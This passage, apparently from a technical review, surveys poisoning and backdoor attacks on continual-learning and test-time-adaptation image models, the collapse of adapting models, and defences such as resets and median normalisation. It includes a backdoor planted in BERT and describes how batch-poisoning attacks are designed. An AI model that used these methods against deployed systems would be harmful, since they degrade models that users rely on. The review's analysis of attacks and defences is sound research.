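| A-GEM | 91% | 88% | 93% |

With Learning without Forgetting, the blind attack succeeded 92% of the time on average, compared with 73–75% for the standard backdoors. The high success rate with generative replay fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a fixed trigger survives in generated images.

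Guo and colleagues also used an orange ball as a trigger and photographed it beside real objects. The attack succeeded on 86% of these photographs against Learning without Forgetting and 82% against generative replay. An attacker could place such a trigger on a street without touching the camera.

Both attacks need more than poisoned data, since the attacker must supply either the training code or a trained network. This access is plausible because companies use public code and downloaded weights. Checking the images in later deliveries would not reveal the attack, but the accuracy losses of up to eight points are large enough to notice if the manufacturer has a clean network to compare with.

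### Spoiling a class before the network learns it

An attacker may want to stop a network from learning something new. In *Catastrophic Learning* (August 2026), Kluss and Bunzel call data that prevents such learning a "learning blocker". They use "catastrophic learning" for an attack that both blocks new learning and causes forgetting.

They tested six attacks in more than 4,480 simulations, about half of them clean runs for comparison. The networks learned ten classes one at a time, either handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The three learners were iCaRL, ER-ACE (a replay method) and DER, which here stands for "dynamically expandable representation", not Dark Experience Replay. DER freezes the old feature extractors and adds a new one at each step.

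The table gives the effect on the target class in CIFAR-10. Each attack involved that class and the one learned just before it.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives the earlier class's images the target's label | Fell for all three learners, by up to 40 points with DER |
| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Replaces the earlier class's images with the target's, under the earlier label | Fell in some cases with iCaRL and ER-ACE, but not with DER |
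| Attraction-Coincident | Alters the target's own images to resemble the earlier class | Near zero |
| Repulsion-Coincident | Alters the target's own images to differ more from the earlier class | Near zero, with one exception |
| Attraction-Preceding | Alters the earlier class's images to resemble the target | No clear change with DER, mixed with the others |
| Repulsion-Preceding | Alters the earlier class's images to differ more from the target | Mixed, with falls of up to about 10 points |

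The first two attacks don't require access to the network, but the attacker needs full control of one class's data and either the name or some images of a later class. The other four use projected gradient descent on a copy of the network, and they altered fewer than half of the 5,000 images in a class.

The near-zero scores are less significant than they look, because in both "coincident" attacks the attacker poisons the images from which the network is supposed to learn the target class. This can prevent learning in any network, whether or not it learns in sequence. The "preceding" attacks are the real test of whether subtle changes to one class can block learning of the next, and these attacks often failed. With iCaRL, Attraction-Preceding increased accuracy on the target class in five of eight cases.

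The two exchange attacks give better evidence for blocking. On handwritten digits, labelling one digit as another that came later cut iCaRL's accuracy on the later digit by up to 62 points. Exchanging the images did the most damage when the attacker poisoned the first digit and targeted the last, cutting accuracy on the last digit by 60 points. On CIFAR-10, exchanging the images also increased forgetting of the earlier class by up to about 25 points.

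But Kluss and Bunzel changed every image of the poisoned class in these two attacks and left smaller amounts of poisoning to future work. Anyone who looked at a few images of that class would see twos labelled as nines. They also tested only one order of classes, so some of the variation may come from which classes were next to each other in that order.

### An attacker who sees only one task

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, had already measured harm to later tasks, although Kluss and Bunzel write that nobody had attacked the learning of new tasks before. Their attacker, much weaker than Kluss and Bunzel's, supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the network or the other tasks. The attacker leaves all the labels correct and only damages the images with ordinary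 corruptions, such as blur, from the set that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed for testing robustness.

One version of the attack blurs every image in the task. The "bait" version blurs every image in half of the classes, so that the network can tell the classes apart by sharpness instead of learning what the objects look like.

The table shows final accuracy on clean test images from CIFAR-10. The network either learned five pairs of classes in sequence with Learning without Forgetting, or trained on all ten classes together. The attacker blurred images from the third pair.

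| Training and test classes | No attack | Whole task blurred | Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence: earlier pairs | 62.3% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| In sequence: poisoned pair | 50.2% | 39.9% | 41.9% |
| In sequence: later pairs | 63.9% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| Together: the two pairs before | 93.4% | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Together: poisoned pair | 93.6% | 0.1% | 46.2% |
| Together: the two pairs after | 92.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |

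When the network trained on all the classes together, the poison ruined only the classes that contained it. In sequential training, it also lowered performance on the earlier pairs by 18.5 points and on the later ones by 13.7. The network had no clean images of other classes to correct what it was learning from the blurred ones.

As on CIFAR-10, the attacks reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 48.8% to about 39–40% with a first task of 50 classes and five more of ten classes each. On Tiny ImageNet, whose images are four times as large in area, blurring a whole task reduced accuracy from 41.3% to 29.7%. EWC lost only one or two points on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy was 33.9% before the attack.

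When Pawlak and colleagues made the protection against forgetting ten times as strong, the attack's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 points to 7.4, but its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 points to 7.1. This may be because the better-protected network retained more of the earlier tasks, which left more for the attack to damage.

The attack must corrupt nearly all the images in the affected classes to work well. Corrupting 80% of them did far less harm than corrupting all of them. Replay with 2,000 stored images also limited the damage. The network still learned the poisoned classes badly, but its accuracy on earlier and later tasks hardly changed. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this test guaranteed that every stored image from another task was clean, which a real system couldn't assume.

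The poison is ordinary blur with correct labels, so a contractor with an out-of-focus camera could deliver similar data by accident. Checking accuracy on images held back from the same delivery would give little warning, since they would be blurred too.

### What a data supplier could do

Suppose the contractor who supplies the night images wants to harm the driving camera but has neither the network's weights nor access to the manufacturer's replay service. The contractor could not use Li and Ditzler's attack or BrainWash as tested, nor could they use Amnesia or either persistent backdoor. A stand-in network might make up for the missing weights, as it did for Kang and colleagues, but Li and Ditzler did not test their attack with one.

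The contractor could still plant a short-lived backdoor by poisoning only about 1% of the data, without any knowledge of the network. Later training may erase it unless the contractor can poison further deliveries. The contractor could also damage what the system learned earlier, at least if the manufacturer keeps no old images. This would require corrupting nearly all the images in about half of the delivery's classes, or a smaller share of the images if the manufacturer uses generative replay. There is weaker evidence that one delivery can secretly block a later one, because the subtle versions of that attack gave mixed results.

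Almost all these experiments used images of 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels and tasks with clear boundaries. On the road, day turns gradually into night and the same classes keep returning, as in the CLAD benchmark. An attacker may not know which data the network will learn next, and clean examples of old classes would keep arriving and could undo some of the damage. Kang and colleagues list streams without known task boundaries as future work.

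The experiments also mostly trained whole networks, whereas many recent continual learners keep a large pretrained backbone frozen. Freezing protects the backbone from poisoned data, but also preserves any backdoor already in it. In the closest test, which used text, Guo and colleagues added two trainable layers to BERT, a pretrained language model, and taught it to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks. They planted a backdoor in the first task that made the model file hockey posts under baseball if they contained a baseball player's name. The backdoor worked 93.4% of the time on average, and 85% of the time after the last task.

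## From 2022: what happens after thousands of updates

A model's own updates can degrade it, even without an attacker. A driving model that receives ten camera frames a second and updates once every 64 frames would make more than 500 updates an hour. From 2022, researchers tested adaptation methods on longer streams and found that many eventually made the model less accurate than the source model it started from.

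### How a model collapses

In test-time adaptation, a wrong prediction causes an update that makes the same mistake more likely on the next similar image. In the earlier two-class example, Tent eventually labelled both images as pedestrians. The next pole would probably get the same label, and the resulting update would strengthen the bias.

When there are many classes, the model's predictions concentrate in a few of them. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) followed ten classes on a stream where every class was equally common. The adapting model predicted a varied mix of classes at first, but the variety shrank abruptly, and eventually the model never predicted any of the ten.

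A collapsed model is unlikely to recover through further updates of the same kind. In the two-class example, the slope of the entropy at 99.9% confidence is about 4% of the slope at 70%, so new images barely change the model.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. By that definition, a model can collapse while still predicting many classes.

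### RDumb

Press and colleagues suspected that the usual test, a sequence of 15 ImageNet corruptions, was too short to reveal collapse. Their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses runs of 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. In batches of 64, each run involves about 117,000 updates, equivalent to about 200 hours of driving for the camera above.

Each image has two corruptions, one fading out while the other builds up. Press and colleagues first measured how well an unadapted ResNet-50 handled each combination, then chose combinations that kept its accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2% throughout a run. A steady decline in an adapting model's accuracy therefore can't be due to the images getting harder.

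They compared seven published methods and some variants with a deliberately simple one, RDumb, which adapts with ETA and restores the source weights after every 1,000 updates. ETA is EATA without the penalty that protects the source model. The table shows average accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | 15 corruptions in sequence | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
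| New normalisation statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA and CoTTA looked safe on the shorter sequence but collapsed on CCC. Recalculating the normalisation statistics for each batch never caused a collapse, since no errors carry over from one batch to the next. Among the published methods whose updates accumulate, only EATA stayed above the source model on all the ResNet-50 streams. But with a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

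Resetting works because adaptation is fast. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The exact reset interval mattered little in a separate test, where accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates. Resetting does not always help, however. With a Swin transformer on the hard streams, RDumb scored 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%.

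Press and colleagues also looked for warning signs of collapse. The adapted weights kept growing during entropy minimisation, but their growth became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Choosing when and what to reset

A reset discards useful adaptation along with the errors. Lim and colleagues measured the effect for RDumb on the hard streams by comparing accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, while the rest raised it by 4.3 points. After a drop, the model needed 214 batches on average to recover. For the camera, that would be about 23 minutes of weaker performance out of the 107 minutes between resets.

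Resets also prevent a model from building on what it learned about conditions that return. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four difficult corruptions 20 times. ROID, which continually blends the adapted weights with the source weights, had an accuracy of 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last when it was reset every 1,000 updates. With their own method, which chooses when to reset and which layers to reset, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

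Their method first averages the model's raw scores over a batch and converts the result to class probabilities $\hat{p}_c$. It then calculates how concentrated the predictions are:

$$C=\sum_c \hat{p}_c\ln\hat{p}_c$$

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so it approaches zero as the predictions concentrate on one class. The method resets when $C$ rises above its running average. The further $C$ is above that average, the more layers the method restores, starting from the output, which wrong labels damage first. A penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation then pulls important parameters back towards their averages from before the resets.

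On the hard CCC streams, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% by itself, 15.4% with regular resets and 22.2% with this method. The paper's headline gain of 44% is the relative difference between the last two figures. On the easy and medium streams, the method beat regular resets by only about two and three points, respectively. Both choices contributed to the result, since in a separate comparison on the hard streams, resetting on a fixed schedule lowered accuracy from 21.4% to 17.2%, and restoring every layer lowered it to 16.0%. The method increased processing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.2 seconds.

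About 38% of the resets still did harm, but the average loss was only 2.5 points and recovery took 32 batches. The concentration measure cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a road that really contains only cars. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is useful in both cases, because updating on a batch dominated by one class harms the model. In a test on one stream, making these unnecessary resets more frequent improved accuracy.

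*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model to its source weights when the entropy of its predictions suddenly departs from its recent average. On nine streams of a million images each, this raised average accuracy from RDumb's 41.6% to 44.2%, with the largest gain on the fastest-changing streams. Moving the weights only part of the way back to the source model brought almost no average improvement.

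Another approach is to strengthen the protection gradually. PeTTA, introduced in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), adjusts its protection according to how far the model has diverged from the source. Over 20 visits to the same CIFAR-100-C corruptions, its error stayed between 34.4% and 35.8%. The protection slows adaptation at first.

PeTTA's results on CCC are less consistent. On medium streams, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% accuracy, well above the source model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.4% on a stream of the same difficulty, which counts as collapse. EATA's results also vary, with Lim and colleagues measuring 0.8% on the hard streams where Press and colleagues had reported 8.7%. Small differences between methods on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence.

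### Keeping the teacher fixed

Sójka and colleagues found that averaged teachers like CoTTA's only delay collapse, although Maharana and colleagues' survey presents them as a protection against it. After 10,000 updates at the common setting, the source weights make up only about 0.005% of the average, and the rest comes from past students, including their mistakes.

Sójka and colleagues stopped updating the teacher. The student can still learn because the two networks receive differently altered copies of each image. They tested four methods on five long streams with two batch sizes, for a total of 40 comparisons. Accuracy ended at least one point below the source model in 21 cases with averaged teachers and in three with fixed teachers.

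A fixed teacher also makes adaptation slower and more limited. On ImageNet-C repeated 20 times, it lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. RDumb still had the best average accuracy over the five streams in batches of 64, at 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best method with a fixed teacher.

*AcTTA* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) instead changes which parameters adapt. It adjusts the activation functions, learning where each one switches on and how steep it is on either side of that point. In convolutional networks, it keeps all the trained weights fixed, including the scales and shifts that Tent updates.

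Kim and colleagues tested how well adapted models still classified source images after one pass through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C. Error was 28.3% with AcTTA, 34.1% with CoTTA and 48.4% with Tent. Updating only the normalisation statistics gave 27.5%, so AcTTA had lost very little. AcTTA also had a lower average error than Tent on the corrupted images, 34.9% against 40.9%. But ETA had also looked stable in tests this short, so a single pass doesn't show whether AcTTA would remain stable over a longer run.

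### Why a short test found no collapse

In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha's *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* reported no sign of collapse for Tent, EATA or new normalisation statistics. The stream of 256 batches cycled through six corruptions of CIFAR-10-C at full severity. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy had risen from 74.37% to 76.37%.

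Repeated images may explain some of this rise. Recalculating the statistics carries nothing over between batches, and it scored exactly 72.46% both times, as it would if the same images were used again. If they were, Tent had already trained on them.

The stream was also short, as 256 updates would take 27 minutes at the camera's rate. Sójka and colleagues tested Tent for much longer on the same type of network, with the same optimiser and learning rate. The first row below comes from Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment, which restarted from the source model for every corruption, and the other rows come from Sójka and colleagues. The source model scored about 56.5% in both studies.

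| Updates without a reset | Tent | New normalisation statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 50, in batches of 200 | 81.4% | 79.6% |
| About 2,350, in batches of 64 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| About 47,000, in batches of 64 | 20.1% | 79.1% |

Entropy minimisation helped in a run of 50 updates, was slightly harmful on balance over a few thousand, and then destroyed the model. The two studies are therefore compatible, although the comparison between 50 updates and a few thousand is inexact because the studies used different batch sizes.

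The learning rate also affects how soon a model collapses. In Kim and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C with batches of 64, a tenfold increase raised Tent's error from 35.6% to 73.3%. Sójka and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulated drive that repeatedly went from day to night. CoTTA scored 50.9% at its default rate, below the unadapted model's 58.4%, but 61.5% at a hundredth of that rate. A car can't choose a rate by comparing scores like these, because it has no labelled frames.

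Difficulty matters because harder streams produce more wrong pseudo-labels. On CCC, ETA stayed above the source model on the easy streams but fell to 1.1% accuracy on the medium ones, with the same number of updates and learning rate. On the short CIFAR-10-C stream, which was easier, Tent classified about three quarters of the noisy images correctly, so most of its updates strengthened correct predictions.

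More updates can also help, but good results on one long stream don't guarantee good results on another. CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 36.8% over one pass and 52.8% over 20 passes, but on the medium CCC stream it fell to 8.3%.

Robot control offers some encouraging evidence. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) adapted the controllers of simulated walking robots as conditions such as rough ground steadily worsened. When the robots returned to normal flat ground, the adapted controllers immediately performed as well as the original. A separate network, trained beforehand to estimate how well each action would turn out, guided the updates. Because this network stayed frozen, like a fixed teacher, the controller's mistakes could not corrupt it. Cameras usually have no comparable guide, so the result may not carry over to perception.

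### Loss of plasticity

Correct labels prevent the feedback loop behind collapse, but a network that trains for long enough can still lose its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, it shows up as poor accuracy on the newest task. The learning blockers described earlier require an attacker, but loss of plasticity can happen without one.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023; work later published in *Nature*, 2024) showed that a network can lose its ability to learn new tasks. The network trained on thousands of tasks made from ImageNet, each of which involved telling two classes of photographs apart. Dohare and colleagues measured how well it learned each new pair, regardless of whether it remembered earlier ones. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

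Dormant units are one cause. A common type of unit outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x+b)$ for inputs $x$ between 0 and 1. If an update lowers $b$ to −2, the output is zero for every input. A small change in $b$ then does not affect the error, so the gradient is zero and training cannot reactivate the unit unless its inputs change. As more units become dormant, the network has fewer left for learning.

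Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds small, regular resets to ordinary training. It estimates how much each unit contributes to the layers after it and replaces a tiny fraction of the least useful ones. A replacement gets new random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb the network's current answers. In their experiments, this maintained the network's ability to learn.

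However, usefulness depends on recent data. A unit that matters only in fog could look useless after a dry summer, so replacing it might preserve plasticity but cause forgetting.

*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) looks for networks that avoid losing plasticity. It gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep linear networks keep their ability to learn, but these networks can only represent linear relationships. As a compromise, it proposes passing each unit's input through both a sine and a cosine. Their slopes are never both zero, so at least one always responds to a small change in the input.

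Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute it to changes in the curvature of the error or to "spectral collapse", as well as work on dormant units. Manufacturers that keep their data can avoid the problem by regularly training a new network from scratch.

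## From 2023: poisoning the stream a model adapts to

The collapses described so far happened on streams that nobody had tampered with. An attacker can also use test-time adaptation to damage a model, because the model learns from whatever inputs it receives. The attacker needs no access to the training data and supplies no labels, since the model makes its own. In 2023 researchers began to measure how much harm such attacks could do.

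Most of them assume a shared service in which many users send images to one model, which processes them in batches. If the model adapts, one user's images can change another user's results through the batch statistics or the weights.

### Shared statistics and lasting updates

Many adapting networks normalise each channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. Suppose a batch contains 200 values for one channel. Honest users' images produce 180 of them, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an attacker's images produce the other 20, all equal to 10. The batch mean becomes 20 × 10/200 = 1. The variance becomes (180 × 1 + 20 × 100)/200 − 1² = 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.15. Normalisation now turns an honest value of 1, which signalled a fairly strong response, into 0 because it equals the batch mean.

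The median moves much less. The attacker's values shift it from the middle of the 180 honest values to a point above 100 of them, which is about 0.14 if the honest values follow a bell curve. The table compares several ways to normalise the batch. The last row measures spread by the median distance from the centre (the median absolute deviation), scaled to equal the standard deviation for a bell curve.

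| Normalisation | Centre | Spread | An honest value of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1 | 3.15 | 0 |
| Median, with the root mean square distance from it | 0.14 | 3.26 | 0.26 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.75 |

If the network calculates new statistics for each batch, this damage ends with the batch, but changes to the weights last longer. In the two-class example used earlier to explain Tent, the model gave an image a 70% chance of being a pedestrian, and updates adjusted a shift shared by all images. Suppose an attacker first sends four batches of another image, which the model gives an 80% chance of being a pole. This could be an ordinary photograph of a pole. Each update lowers the shared shift. When the honest user then sends the first image, the model gives it only a 49% chance of being a pedestrian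 and labels it a pole.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, introduced the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA). The attacker adds images to a batch and leaves everyone else's images alone. To make the model give a chosen image $x_{\text{target}}$ the wrong label $y_{\text{wrong}}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{X_{\text{mal}}}\;L\big(f(x_{\text{target}};\,\theta^*(X_{\text{mal}}\cup X_{\text{others}})),\,y_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

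where $X_{\text{mal}}$ are the attacker's images, $X_{\text{others}}$ are the rest of the batch, and $\theta^*$ is the model after it has adapted to both. The search is the same kind of projected gradient descent that testers use for evasion attacks. Because one batch changes the weights only slightly, Wu and colleagues mostly ignored that change and attacked the statistics alone. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses.

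They assumed a white-box attacker, such as a malicious insider, who could also read the other users' images. In most tests the attacker's images could have any valid pixel values. The table shows how often the target image received the chosen label in batches of 200.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR-10-C, new statistics only | CIFAR-10-C, Tent | ImageNet-C, new statistics only | ImageNet-C, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
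| 5 | – | – | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | – | – |

Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more normalisation layers are easier to attack. On CIFAR-10-C, attacks using 40 images succeeded less often against a VGG-19, which has 16 such layers, than against a ResNet-26, which has 28.

In another version of the attack, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible across all the benign images, which also requires knowing their correct labels. With 20 malicious images in each batch of 200, Tent's error rate on ImageNet-C rose from 45.5% to 75.0%.

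The attack still worked when Wu and colleagues restricted the attacker. Changing 32 images by at most 8/255 per pixel, which people can hardly see, was enough for almost certain success on ImageNet-C. When the attacker couldn't see the other images and used training images with similar noise instead, success against Tent fell from 92% to 52% with five malicious images, but only from 100% to 92% with ten.

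TePA, which Cong and colleagues also introduced in 2023, aims to do lasting damage to the model's weights. The attacker doesn't know the deployed model's weights but can train a stand-in of a different design on similar data. They then alter images to make the stand-in as uncertain as possible and feed them all to the deployed model before any honest user arrives. When later teams adapted TePA to their own conditions, its effect varied widely. In one test it raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 33.8%, and in another by only about one percentage point.

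### What a real attacker can see

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. An adapting model's weights change with every batch and normally stay on the provider's server. A cloud service doesn't show one customer's images to another, and an attacker can't count on having sole access before other customers arrive.

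Their own attacker knows only the model's design and its original weights, which are often public. Starting from those weights, the attacker trains a local copy to reproduce the service's answers to the attacker's queries, then uses the copy to design the next poisoned images. In one version, the images make the model uncertain among the wrong classes, which produces large and misleading updates. In the other, they make the model give confident wrong answers, spread over many classes, that can pass a confidence filter.

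The attack also requires the poisoned images' internal features to stay close to those of ordinary images. Without this condition, the model can treat the poison as a separate kind of data, and what it learns from the poison has little effect on honest users. Under the confident version of the attack, EATA's error was 20.2% without the condition and 45.2% with it.

The next table shows errors on honest users' images when Su and colleagues spread the poison evenly over the stream. For each method, it gives the worst result among the seven attacks tried on CIFAR-10-C and the five tried on ImageNet-C.

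| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

Poisoning raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.72% to 73.86%, far above the error of a model that never adapts. It raised CoTTA's from 16.46% to at most 18.34%. On ImageNet-C, every poisoned model still made fewer errors than the unadapted one, so a provider would have done better to adapt, even under attack.

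Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work suggested, but their attacker is unrealistically strong in other ways. Poisoned images make up half the stream, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, almost ten times the usual limit of 8/255.

Hiding the current weights also gave little protection. Against Tent, poison designed on a copy of the model worked as well as poison designed on the current model itself, with errors of 73.9% and 73.6%. EATA's error was 23.3% when the attacker used only the original weights, 45.2% with the copy and 52.3% with the current weights. The attacker trains the copy on the full class probabilities that the service returns, so a service that returned only labels would probably be harder to copy.

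CoTTA's low figures come from attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. The most damaging were older attacks that Su and colleagues had included for comparison. On ImageNet-C, one of these raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4% when the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period instead of spreading it out. An attack designed against CoTTA's averaged weights might do more damage.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues placed malicious and honest images in the same batch, where most of the damage comes through the batch statistics. Su and colleagues describe placing poisoned batches between honest ones, which mainly tests whether harm persists in the weights. CoTTA's good results in that second setup are weak evidence that it would protect users who share a batch with an attacker.

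On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error was 60.3% without any attack. One of the older attacks, which trained the poisoned images towards arbitrary wrong labels, reduced the error to 33.9%. Tent was already collapsing, and the poison may have interrupted this.

### Attacks without labels

DIA needs the correct labels of the honest images to raise the overall error. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that even an insider would see only the model's predictions. When they ran DIA with those predictions instead of the labels, it raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 20.7%, compared with 33.6% with the labels. But an attacker who can see other people's photographs could label many of them by eye, so missing labels would mainly hinder automated attacks.

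The Feature Collapse Attack doesn't need labels. In a well-trained network, the internal features of images from one class form a tight cluster, and the network in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest cluster centre. The attack alters the attacker's images so that adaptation moves the benign images' features away from these centres and far from where they were before the update. This scattering accounts for most of the increase in error. On its own, it raised Tent's error to 33.1%, compared with 38.0% for the complete attack.

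The attacker controlled 40 images in a batch of 200 and could change each pixel by at most 8/255. On ImageNet-C, Tent's error rose from 42.3% to 50.6%, about the same as when DIA was given the correct labels. When the attacker knew only the original weights, Tent's errors were slightly lower, at 36.0% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.6% on ImageNet-C. The attacker still has to see the other users' images, because the attack measures how their features change.

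*R.I.P* (2024) describes a black-box attack in which the attacker never has access to the weights, other users' images or data like the training set. The attack, whose name stands for "Reusing Incorrect Predictions", exploits mistakes that adaptation then reinforces. It aims only to make the model collapse, which a provider would notice sooner than a few errors chosen by the attacker.

### Triggers that work through adaptation

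An attack that forces many images into one class is visible because that class suddenly becomes common in the model's output. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, May 2026) describes an attack that affects only inputs containing a trigger, such as a small patch. It behaves like a backdoor, although the training data and the released model are both clean. The attacker's images create the effect when they are in the same batch as the victims' images.

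The attacker knows the original weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. To prepare, the attacker repeatedly divides their own images into three random groups. One group carries the trigger and stands in for the victims, one carries small alterations, and one stays unchanged to represent honest users. The attacker optimises the alterations to make the model assign the images with the trigger to the chosen class without changing its predictions for the unchanged images.

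These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the search steps. When they were weighted equally, the attack succeeded only 37.7% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, so Nguyen and Nguyen put success first and adjusted each step towards stealth only as far as that priority allowed. This raised the average success rate to 91.0%.

The table shows how often images with a trigger received the attacker's label. One trigger was a patch and the other a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The attacker could change pixels in their own images by up to 16/255.

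| Data and trigger | No attack, Tent | Attack, Tent | Attack, EATA | Attack, SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, wave | 2.9% | 89.6% | 90.2% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, patch | 2.8% | 79.3% | 80.3% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-C, wave | 0.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-C, patch | 0.1% | 92.3% | 88.5% | 92.3% |

This attacker succeeds under Su and colleagues' main conditions, so it can harm users who share a batch without seeing their images or the current weights. The evidence that the attack is hard to detect is mixed. It distorted the distribution of predicted labels much less than the Feature Collapse Attack did. But on two other measures, which compare the model's confidence and consistency with normal adaptation, it did about as badly as a version not designed for stealth.

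### Poisoning a fleet

In federated learning, each device trains its own copy of a model and sends the changes to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. The raw images stay on the device. A fleet of cars could share what it learns about fog this way, but a compromised car could then affect the others through the model changes it sends.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) applies Su and colleagues' approach to this arrangement. The attacker sees only the combined model the server sends out, and uses that model's recent history to estimate what the other devices are contributing. In the main test, five of the ten devices were malicious, and each poisoned half the images in each of its batches. The table gives the accuracy of the honest devices.

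| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, attack | CIFAR-100-C, no attack | CIFAR-100-C, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, devices share updates | 81.2% | 78.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% |
| CoTTA, devices share updates | 81.6% | 74.8% | 65.9% | 50.7% |
| Tent, no sharing | 81.1% | 81.0% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| CoTTA, no sharing | 81.8% | 78.5% | 66.2% | 61.7% |

CoTTA lost more than Tent, the opposite of Su and colleagues' result. Iftee and colleagues attribute this to CoTTA updating more weights, all of which pass through the server. But honest devices running CoTTA lost 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C even when they shared nothing, which should have left the attacker no way to reach them. Sharing can therefore explain only about half of CoTTA's 6.8-point loss.

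The server's method of combining updates made almost no difference. Honest devices running Tent on CIFAR-100-C ended at about 55% accuracy with each of the four methods tested, including two that give each device a model suited to its own data. Batch size mattered more. When Iftee and colleagues cut batches from 200 images to ten, overall accuracy on CIFAR-100-C under attack fell from 63.5% to 47.0%. Smaller batches also meant many more rounds of sharing, which may have contributed to the drop.

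### Median-based and blended statistics

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) base a defence, *MedBN*, on the median from the first example. It replaces the mean in every normalisation layer with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls less than half the batch.

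The attacker in the tests knew the model, the defence, the whole batch and its labels. With 40 malicious images in batches of 200, the targeted attack on Tent succeeded 72.4% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary normalisation and 18.4% with MedBN. With 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C, MedBN reduced the success rate from 91.5% to 0.4%.

The defence makes the model slightly less accurate when nobody is attacking. For a model that updates only its normalisation statistics, MedBN raised the error from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C.

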